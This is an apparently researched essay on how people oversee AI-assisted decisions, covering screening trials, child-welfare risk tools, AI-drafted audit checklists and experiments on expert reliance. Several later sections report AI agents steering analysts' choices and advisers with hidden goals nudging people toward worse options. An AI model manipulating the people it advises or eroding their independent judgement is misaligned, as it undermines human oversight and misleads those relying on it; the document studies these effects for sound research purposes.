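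The readers could see the risk score from the start, but the software's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the reading. The researchers wanted the score to help readers raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and overlook fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. However, readers may have missed cancers in low-scoring scans because they expected to find nothing. The number of cancers they found can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't include the ones they missed.

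Screening programs can estimate sensitivity, which the benefits office can't, by counting interval cancers, the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women up and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). With these counted as missed cases, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355).

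The result is strong evidence that this form of triage did not let more cancers through, and weaker evidence that it let fewer through. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers had set 20% as the largest increase they would accept. In comments that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes, they acknowledge that the trial lacked the statistical power to show that AI-supported screening was better on this measure.

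The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation, because finding a cancer raises measured sensitivity whether or not it would ever have caused harm. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet screening found 76 more in the AI group while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up without AI. Finding them early may save lives, and Hernström and colleagues note that they were mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm.

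Radiologists did, however, find fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), though the difference may well be due to chance. MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from triage.

In MASAI, unlike at the benefits office, a person read every scan, and a woman with a low score had one reader instead of two. If the benefits office copied this design, one officer would check each of the 9,500 low-scoring claims and two would check each of the other 500. At half an hour per check, that would take 5,250 hours instead of 250. The Swedish programme could save so much work because it started with two readers per scan. An office with too few staff to check every claim once has no second check to remove.

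The other difference is that missed cancers tend to be found later. They grow, women go to the doctor, and the researchers can link the diagnosis to the earlier scan. Nothing similar alerts the office to a fraud it missed. People whose payments it wrongly stops are likely to complain, so it gets far more feedback about false alarms than about misses.

### Calls about children at risk

Staff at Allegheny County's hotline also saw every case, and a technical error showed how they dealt with wrong scores. The county's tool rates each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of these records, so the tool displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the scores staff should have seen.

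Staff compensated for many of the errors in the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The tool labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. They sent 66% of labelled calls for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. When a call should have had the label, staff were about equally likely to send it for investigation however low the displayed score was.

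They could do this because, besides the score, they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, where the correct values were still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started the job later would do as well.

This is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine, but these errors were relatively easy to catch, because someone who looks at the right record can see that a zero is wrong. If the records contained no trace of some danger, the correctly calculated score would be as low as the displayed one, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem. The study's evidence on the quality of decisions also has a selective labels problem. After the tool arrived, 21% of the referrals that staff investigated led to new services for the family, up from 18%, but there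 is no such figure for the calls that staff turned down.

Staff decisions also produced smaller racial disparities than the tool alone would have. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found this again when they reran an earlier analysis with updated county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado avoids the problem of missing outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children whose families had been reported. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams deciding whether to investigate could look up a risk score. They did so in at least 73% of those decisions, after hearing the new allegation read aloud. The score came mostly from the family's history and did not take the new allegation into account, so the team and the tool had partly different information.

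Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. A combined index of possible harm also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have used the score as a prompt to consider the new allegation alongside the family's history, and they gained most on complicated reports. In simulations, Grimon and Mills found that people with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone.

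Unaided triage was not a safe alternative. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian data that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, since children get hurt for other reasons and many mistreated children never see a doctor. But the hospital records covered the whole state, including children the county had decided not to visit. The county's files include an investigator's findings for only about 30% of reports, and many of the other families never learn they were reported.

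## Review forms and audit checklists drafted by AI

Staff at the Allegheny hotline could correct a wrong score because they had heard about the call and could look up whatever they liked. Many reviewers work through a form instead, and they mostly look for what is on it. In the benefits office, officers fill in a form for each claim. Once a year, an auditor fills in a checklist for the whole office, to check that the model, the queue and the staff are working properly. The answers are usually yes, no or not applicable, and a language model can draft the checklist in minutes.

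### From rulebook to tick box

Suppose the office uploads the benefit regulations, its own guidance and five years of audit reports. The model proposes 40 items, each citing one of these documents. A manager trims the list to fit the time available, and the auditor works through the remaining items. The draft draws on hundreds of pages the manager would never have read in full, and next year's auditor can repeat the same checks and compare the answers.

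Here is an invented example of what the auditor might receive:

| Item on the checklist | What can still be wrong if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is there an up-to-date document describing how the model scores claims? | The model may no longer work that way |
| Does every claim in the queue have a recorded decision? | The system may have closed some claims at the deadline |
| Does every stopped payment have a reason on file? | Officers may have accepted a reason that the system suggested |
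| Did the office test the model's accuracy this year? | The test may have used only claims that officers reviewed |
| Have all officers completed their training? | They may still miss most of the model's errors |
| Did the office answer complaints within 20 days? | Claimants may not know that they have grounds to complain |

An office could get six yeses and still have serious problems. No item covers underpayment, groups of claims that share an address, or the 9,500 claims that never reach an officer. If an officer clears a claim and the system stops the payment again a month later, no answer on this form will change. The auditor also has nowhere to report a problem that isn't on the list.

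Some of these gaps come from the source documents. Audit reports record what earlier auditors looked for, so if those auditors only examined overpayments, the reports contain nothing about people who received too little. Reports that predate the fraud model can't contain findings about its queue. A language model can suggest risks that aren't in the files, because its training data covers many other audits. But if the manager wants a source for every item, those suggestions will be removed first.

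Trimming the checklist creates other gaps. Suppose the auditor can answer 30 of the 40 draft items from documents, at ten minutes each, and the other ten need tests that take three hours each. With eight hours available, the manager can keep all 30 document items but only one test. The list then covers 31 of the 40 items, or 78%, which sounds thorough, but it leaves out nine of the ten tests.

The items that remain will tend to establish whether something exists, not whether it works. An auditor can answer "Does the office have a procedure for restoring payments after a successful appeal?" in a minute. To find out whether the procedure works, the auditor would have to check when each claimant in 30 successful appeals got their money. Regulations often require an organisation to have a procedure, so a model that turns each requirement into a question will produce many questions about whether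 a procedure exists.

The fixed answers also lose information. If staff stopped following the appeals procedure in March, neither yes nor no is right. An auditor who runs out of time may tick "not applicable", and the next reader won't know that nobody checked.

### When AI also trims the list

An office could also have software do the trimming. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) studied this step for personality questionnaires, where a language model can write thousands of statements but experts have time to examine only a few dozen.

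Two language models wrote statements about 20 attributes, such as "curious" and "disciplined", and Brooks kept 32,000 of them. An embedding model then converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program used these numbers to drop statements that were redundant or didn't belong to a stable group. It ranked the rest by how well they matched the intended attribute and put the top two for each attribute on a 40-item form for experts.

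Brooks repeated the process with different embedding models on the same statements. The forms covered the same 20 attributes, but two forms typically shared only 6 of their 40 statements. The embedding models ranked the statements fairly similarly overall, but each form had room for so few that small differences near the top of the ranking changed most of what the experts would see.

A less drastic change also affected which statements ended up on the form. Brooks used two methods to decide which statements to drop. Under one rule, a statement remained a candidate if either method kept it, and under the other, both had to keep it. The stricter rule removed 35% of the eligible statements, and forms built under the two rules typically shared 29 of 40 statements.

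Each run started with 20 statements per attribute, and screening sometimes removed all of them. With one method, this happened in 119 of 1,596 cases using one embedding model and in 27 of 1,600 using another. The final forms still covered every attribute because Brooks pooled many runs. An office that generates its checklist only once could end up with no statements for some attributes.

Brooks ran the whole study on computers, without experts or respondents, so it can't show that any form was worse than another. Two questionnaire statements about curiosity may be interchangeable, but audit items are less so. An item about whether an appeals procedure exists and an item about whether claimants got their money could both fill a space marked "appeals", and a manager who checked only that the list covered every topic would see no difference.

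Brooks recommends giving experts a record of what the software removed and which items narrowly missed selection. When one of the analyses repeatedly failed to finish, Brooks recorded its results as unknown instead of counting the statements as rejected. A checklist can make the same distinction by including "not checked" as an answer.

Software that checks the wording of items won't necessarily help with their substance. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviewed 14 reports on using AI to find flaws in exam questions. It found that AI can often handle surface checks but has more difficulty judging content and rewriting questions reliably. The evidence is uneven, and the review's first author had co-written five of the 14 reports. If the same holds for audits, an AI check would be better at catching an ambiguous item about training records than at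 recognising that the audit should look at something else.

### What people overlook in an incomplete list

All this would matter less if auditors noticed the gaps. The classic evidence on whether people notice such gaps comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. One diagram showed why a car might fail to start.

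Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book of articles written for the CIA, describes a version of the experiment with experienced mechanics. One group saw a tree with seven main branches and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". A second group saw the same tree with three branches missing. Failures of those kinds now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the full amount the first group had given the missing three, but it rose by only half as much.

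The following invented numbers show what an adjustment of half means:

| Failures per 100 | Full tree | Shorter tree, full adjustment | Shorter tree, half adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches later removed | 40 | – | – |
| Three branches that remain | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| All other problems | 10 | 50 | 30 |

In the last column, 20 failures have moved to causes that don't explain them. Non-mechanics did much worse than the mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for missing branches, but not fully.

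One reason may be that people start by dividing their estimate equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes this explanation on the basis of five studies. Each branch would start at about 14 failures in 100 when there are seven branches, and at 25 when there are four. The estimate for "all other problems" would therefore rise when branches are removed, even if the mechanic never considered what was missing. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

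If auditors do something similar, the number of items on a subject could affect how important it seems to them. A model given five years of reports on overpayments might write eight items about overpayment and one about underpayment. The auditor may then treat underpayment as a minor risk, even though the checklist covers both.

These experiments measured people's estimates, not how they search for a fault. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong with the battery, fuel or engine knows to keep looking because the car still won't start. An auditor who finishes a checklist gets no such signal, and the underpaid claimants may not know that anything is wrong.

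The mechanics also had a branch for everything else and didn't use it enough. An "any other concerns" box on the audit form is worth adding but probably not sufficient, because an open question isn't much use until someone suspects a gap. In *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff points out that patients could always ask their doctors about side effects the doctors hadn't mentioned, but rarely do.

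Auditors often use lists of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud, such as dishonest managers. Pincus tested a red-flag questionnaire in 1989. Auditors who used it considered a wider and more consistent range of information, but they judged the risk less well than other auditors in a case with fraud, and no differently in a case without it.

Asare and Wright reported a similar result in 2004. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one, although the case did involve fraud. Auditors with a standard audit programme also planned less effective tests than those who designed their own.

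A long checklist may make evidence of fraud seem weaker. If three of 40 red flags are present, the auditor ticks "no" 37 times, and the company can look fairly safe even if one of the three is as serious as the finance director lying about a bank account. Neither experiment shows that this explains the lower ratings. Both also used written cases, so they don't show how many frauds an audit firm would miss by adopting a checklist.

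Other prompts can do better. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* (2008) asked some auditors to connect the red flags and unusual figures explicitly to the goals of the client's managers, and those auditors identified more fraud risks. In the benefits office, a comparable prompt that reviewers couldn't answer with a tick might be "If someone wanted to get a false claim past this model, what would they do?"

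### Lists that prevent omissions

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals in eight cities introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared patients before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements could explain part of the drop.

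Later results varied. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the health ministry had made hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. The hospitals reported using the checklist for nearly all operations, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. A year later, Haugen and colleagues published a trial in which two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. One possible reason for the difference is that some teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing much else.

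The surgical list has an advantage over the benefits checklist because it covers steps that every operation needs but people sometimes forget, and the team can correct an omission on the spot, for example by giving a missed antibiotic. The audit items concern what other people did months ago, so the auditor can finish the list without fixing anything. The surgical list also prompts the team to discuss unexpected steps and concerns about the particular patient, which gives people a chance to raise something that isn't on it.

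Both sets of evidence can be right. A checklist helps people remember what they already know, but it can also make them less likely to look further. Fischhoff writes that a checklist for journalists helps people use all the knowledge they have "and acknowledge what they leave out", though it doesn't create knowledge.

An office can also find gaps without having to imagine them. Fischhoff recommends diagrams that account for every unit of a material entering a process, because whatever goes in must end up somewhere. Researchers who traced mercury this way concluded that pollution controls had replaced a few large sources with many smaller ones without reducing the total released.

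The benefits office can do the same with claims. If the log-in records show that officers opened only 430 of the 500 claims in the queue, the auditor will look for the other 70 and discover that the system closed them at the deadline. This method finds claims that no officer opened, but not claims that an officer opened and decided wrongly.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A form can also make one answer take more work than another, as when an officer has to write reasons for rejecting a deduction. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Their paper, *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, is a different work from Ugale's of the same name.

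Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure, supposedly from an AI, and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right value if they clicked "incorrect", while the others could move on. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

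People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of both the wrong figures and the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in corrections remained.

So the extra work lowered people's conditional catch rate but didn't make them worse at the task as a whole. An office that tracks only accuracy might even see the change as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Beck and colleagues suggest that an organisation that wants more errors reported could have one group judge the figures and another correct them.

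The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage is based on very few tables, and specialists would probably have caught more of the errors involving the rules. Still, these results are a reason to doubt a form that mostly asks whether two numbers match. Reviewers will answer that question well but may approve a figure that matches its source and shouldn't have been included.

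Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong AI figures instead of three right ones. People with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But the researchers hadn't assigned those attitudes, so making reviewers more suspicious might not have the same effect. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI's figures helped or harmed.

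### Mandatory checkpoints

Some systems let people change the AI's questions before the work goes ahead. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built one for systematic literature reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question. AI agents draft the research questions and search terms, and later write the report. The system stops at three checkpoints, where the researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and approve the report.

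A person can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation. Suppose the AI drafts a search for studies of "benefit fraud" and leaves out "welfare fraud", the usual American term. The researcher approves the search, chooses carefully among the British papers it finds and checks the report against them. Each approval is reasonable given what was on the screen, but the American studies are missing, and checking more carefully at the second and third checkpoints wouldn't find them.

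Islam and colleagues had 63 people try the system for about 15 minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 35% chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and average trust was neutral. About 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene manually. People who trusted the output more also expected to save more time.

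This is weak evidence about what people would do. Some participants may have taken "additional" checking to mean checks beyond the three checkpoints, and the study didn't measure whether they skipped any. It also didn't measure the quality of the reports, so it can't show whether the trust was misplaced. Islam and colleagues suggest more demanding checkpoints where an error would do most harm, such as requiring the researcher to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it. That would catch more errors in claims about the papers the system found. To find papers the system missed, the researcher would need to search separately, or at least write down some search terms before seeing the AI's.

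None of these experiments tested an AI-drafted audit checklist. Brooks had no reviewers, Beck and colleagues' participants checked one figure at a time, and Islam and colleagues asked people about their trust. A direct test would give auditors identical files containing known problems. Some auditors would use an AI-drafted list, some a list by experienced colleagues, and some no list. The researchers would need to choose the problems before anyone drafted the lists, and count separately how many each group found on and off its list. An AI-drafted list might help auditors find more of the problems on it but fewer of the others, and a single total could hide that difference.

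## Clarifying questions, options and arguments put to experts

A chat assistant can ask a reviewer questions as the work goes on, offer options that fit the replies and argue for one of them, whereas a form puts the same prewritten questions to everyone. This can make the assistant's answers more useful, but it also changes how people check them. Two experiments published in the autumn of 2026 measured this change, one with members of the public and the other with professional analysts.

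### Two questions before an answer

For *Is That Clear?*, researchers recruited 180 people online to take advice from a chat assistant on everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. Each person worked through three scenarios. Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a personal preference. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the person could install it themselves or have someone else do it.

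Half of the participants got the assistant's answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and the answer followed their choices. Where the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the software picked one at random. The answers for both groups came from the same set of prepared paragraphs.

Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the requirements. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might read about one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. They could catch this by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it. The instructions told participants to evaluate each answer against the requirements but never mentioned errors.

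| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reading and accepted more answers, right or wrong. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and p = 0.075). So the evidence is good that the questions made people more willing to accept an answer, but only suggestive that they made people overlook more faults overall.

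Some of the extra acceptance probably had a harmless cause. The people who weren't asked got answers based on random preferences, so they had more reason to want changes. They asked for something more to their taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. A person who asked for a different hotel didn't count as accepting the answer, even if they had missed its fault. The 13-point gap in accepting faulty answers may therefore exaggerate how much the groups differed in catching faults.

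A comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative. These people accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named 23% of the faults in the parts they were asked about and 37% of the faults elsewhere. People who got no questions named 38%, almost the same as the 37%, so the drop in detection was concentrated in the parts the assistant had asked about.

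Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the AI asks an officer whether to average a claimant's rent over three months or six, and then drafts a decision that follows the reply. Having answered a question about the rent, the officer may be less likely to check whether the tenancy exists.

Noticing a problem didn't always lead people to act on it. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had spotted it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph alone in 24% of the cases where they said they had spotted the fault, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected something was wrong. Some may have overstated what they noticed once they knew the answer. Of the 180 participants, 143 also said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, which seems inconsistent with how few faults participants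 named.

Nobody had to use the lock or live in the apartment, and people might check more carefully when they do. On the other hand, the researchers had chosen a kind of fault that was relatively easy to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Professionals working in their own field might be harder to lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics used to study cause and effect.

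The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or end it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board required a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four decisions about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two defensible options for each, along with the recommendation itself:

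| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | Each farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
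| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

These choices can decide the outcome. In a made-up example, farms with an adviser grow 6% more per hectare but also spend 4% more, so their yield per dollar rises by only about 2%. The service passes the board's test on yield per hectare and fails it on yield per dollar, though both calculations are correct.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts knew about neither the coin flip nor the instructions. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen its option about half the time. On the four decisions about method, they chose it 86% of the time.

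The agent's position on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. It shifted analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that went against their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

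But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The researchers could predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service 82% of the time, knowing only which sides the coin flips had assigned on the questions of method. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but this kind of influence is plausible because an analyst can resist the agent's advice on the last question and still reach the answer that its earlier advice led to.

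When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, so few analysts seem to have changed their minds unless the agent disagreed. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. The 60% figure is therefore probably based on a few dozen decisions at most.

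In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent didn't mislead them about the option it favoured, but it rarely told them why a competent colleague might choose the other.

### What the analysts wrote down

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. When the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the other analysts.

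The people outside the 15% weren't necessarily hiding anything. If someone asks why you measured yield per hectare, "because land is what limits these farms" is a fair reply, whoever thought of it first. But this makes written reasons a poor record of who made the decision. The reasons on file for stopped payments in the benefits office have the same weakness.

People also overlook influences on their judgement when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

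凤凰网 reports that neither experience, education nor level of trust in AI reliably protected the analysts in Anthropic's trial. The trial had only 50 people, so it may have missed a protective effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found signs of one among 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into pieces and examined the agent's work.

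The two results are compatible. Expertise helps a person recognise an invalid solution, and there were many chances to produce one in the hiring test. In Anthropic's trial both options were sound, so an expert who inspected the agent's proposal would find nothing wrong with it. To resist the proposal, the expert had to think of the alternative and have a reason to prefer it.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so registration does not rule out that they adjusted the plan to fit early data. A 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on such adjustments, so the late registration matters more for the weaker results.

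The trial used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years of professional experience or less. People who had advised farms for a decade might have had firmer views on what to measure. Most importantly, the researchers had told the agent to take a side, so the 86% may not apply to an agent without that instruction.

### The comparison without AI

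In the trial, however, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison was not randomised. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 11 chose to work without AI. If so, the 55% figure represents six flawed analyses out of 11. People who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or patience with an online study, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the agent. Still, an agent that writes working code probably prevents some of those flaws.

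A decision can have fewer flaws and still reflect less independent judgement. The agent may have corrected a faulty regression and also settled whether the cooperative cared about land or money. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors won't find the second kind of influence, because the decision contains no error. Turner makes a similar point about analyses that look sound but depend on judgement calls their author barely considered.

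### When everyone uses the same agent

The researchers assigned the agent's positions by coin flip, so different analysts got different advice, but ordinary users don't get that variety. When the agent ran without assigned positions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose the board hires two analysts for independent opinions, and each would normally be as likely to choose yield per hectare as yield per unit of cost. Without an agent, they would agree half the time. If both use the same agent, and each chooses the measure the agent promotes 86% of the time, they will agree about 76% of the time. The board may take their agreement as confirmation, although much of it comes from the shared agent. An agent that hasn't been told to argue for a side might influence the analysts less, so the increase in agreement would be smaller.

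Human teams often disagree when they analyse the same data. In one project, many teams examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and a later reanalysis traced much of the variation in their results to the researchers' beliefs. Those beliefs affected choices such as which countries and survey years to include. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave the same question to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without an instruction to hold an anti-immigration view. The average estimate moved from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations for both agents, which is no detectable change. The instruction did change some of the agents' methodological choices, but in different directions from those seen in people with the same belief.

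That is partly good news, since a user here couldn't get the answer they wanted just by telling the agent what to believe. But when human teams disagree, readers learn that the answer depends on the method, whereas a hundred analysts who all accept the same agent's defaults could produce a narrow range of estimates and make the question look settled. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this kind of false consensus in AI safety research too, where researchers may use a model to help judge whether models are safe.

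### Explanations for rejecting an idea

Organisations often ask an AI system to explain its recommendations so that people can judge them better. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this practice. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

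Evaluators with AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. This figure covers all evaluators with AI assistance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. The rationales did increase agreement, most of all when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales increased agreement but did not improve decisions further. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. An explanation can therefore fail to help people oversee AI even when the AI's advice is useful.

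### Persuasion, effort and the feeling of being understood

People may go along with an AI because its arguments convince them, because checking takes effort, or because they feel it has already understood what they need. A remedy for one of these causes may do little about the others.

The analysts who switched sides are good evidence of persuasion. They had already formed a view, so they weren't just accepting the first suggestion, and they seldom switched unless the agent disagreed. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), adds evidence from decisions where one option was clearly best. The 233 participants rated their options before and after talking to an adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior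 option roughly five- to eightfold, which indifference between equally good options can't explain.

The repeated arguments are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look. An analyst who accepted the agent's choice just to save time would still have to fill in the box marked "why", and repeating the agent's argument would be the easiest way to do it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were convinced or just went along. In *Is That Clear?*, persuasive wording can't explain much of the difference between the groups, since both read paragraphs from the same pool.

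Saving effort could explain why analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions, and why reading times were shorter after clarifying questions. However, people who had answered questions didn't rate the evaluation as significantly less demanding than the others did. A general wish to finish sooner would also make them careless about the whole answer, so it doesn't explain why they let through more faults in the parts they had discussed.

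People may have shown that pattern because they felt understood. On seven-point scales, those who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7), though their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. They may have considered a subject settled once the assistant had asked about it and used their reply. Checking it again would then seem like wasted effort, so this explanation partly overlaps with the previous one.

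The researchers acknowledge that personalisation could also explain the result. The paragraphs on those subjects matched what people had just said they wanted, and people may scrutinise a paragraph less when it suits them, even without a conversation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by collecting preferences in a survey a week earlier and giving one group equally personalised answers without asking any questions. If that group let through as many faults as people who were asked questions, personalisation would be the main cause.

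Feeling understood probably explains little of how the analysts responded. The agent usually gave its opinion before they had expressed one, so it hadn't shown that it understood their views. Advice that comes first can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Anchoring can occur without a good argument or rapport. The trial didn't test it separately.

### When following the AI is reasonable

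It would be a mistake to count all this agreement as failure. In the clarifying-questions experiment, people accepted more correct answers as well as more faulty ones. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty, and people accept them at the rates in that experiment:

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers accepted | 39 | 52 |
| Correct answers sent back | 351 | 216 |
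| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 93.4% | 92.9% |

With the questions, people accept 13 more faulty answers and send back 135 fewer correct ones. On these figures, the questions are worth asking if accepting a faulty answer is less than about ten times as bad as sending back a correct one. That may be true for earbuds, but probably not for stopping someone's benefits. The rates could also change when faults are rarer, since two thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty.

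The bottom row gives less reason to rely on human approval. Without any review, 90% of these answers would be correct. Among the answers people accepted, about 93% were correct, with or without the questions. The participants weren't trained reviewers, and many sent answers back for reasons of taste, but approval at these rates is weak evidence that an answer is right.

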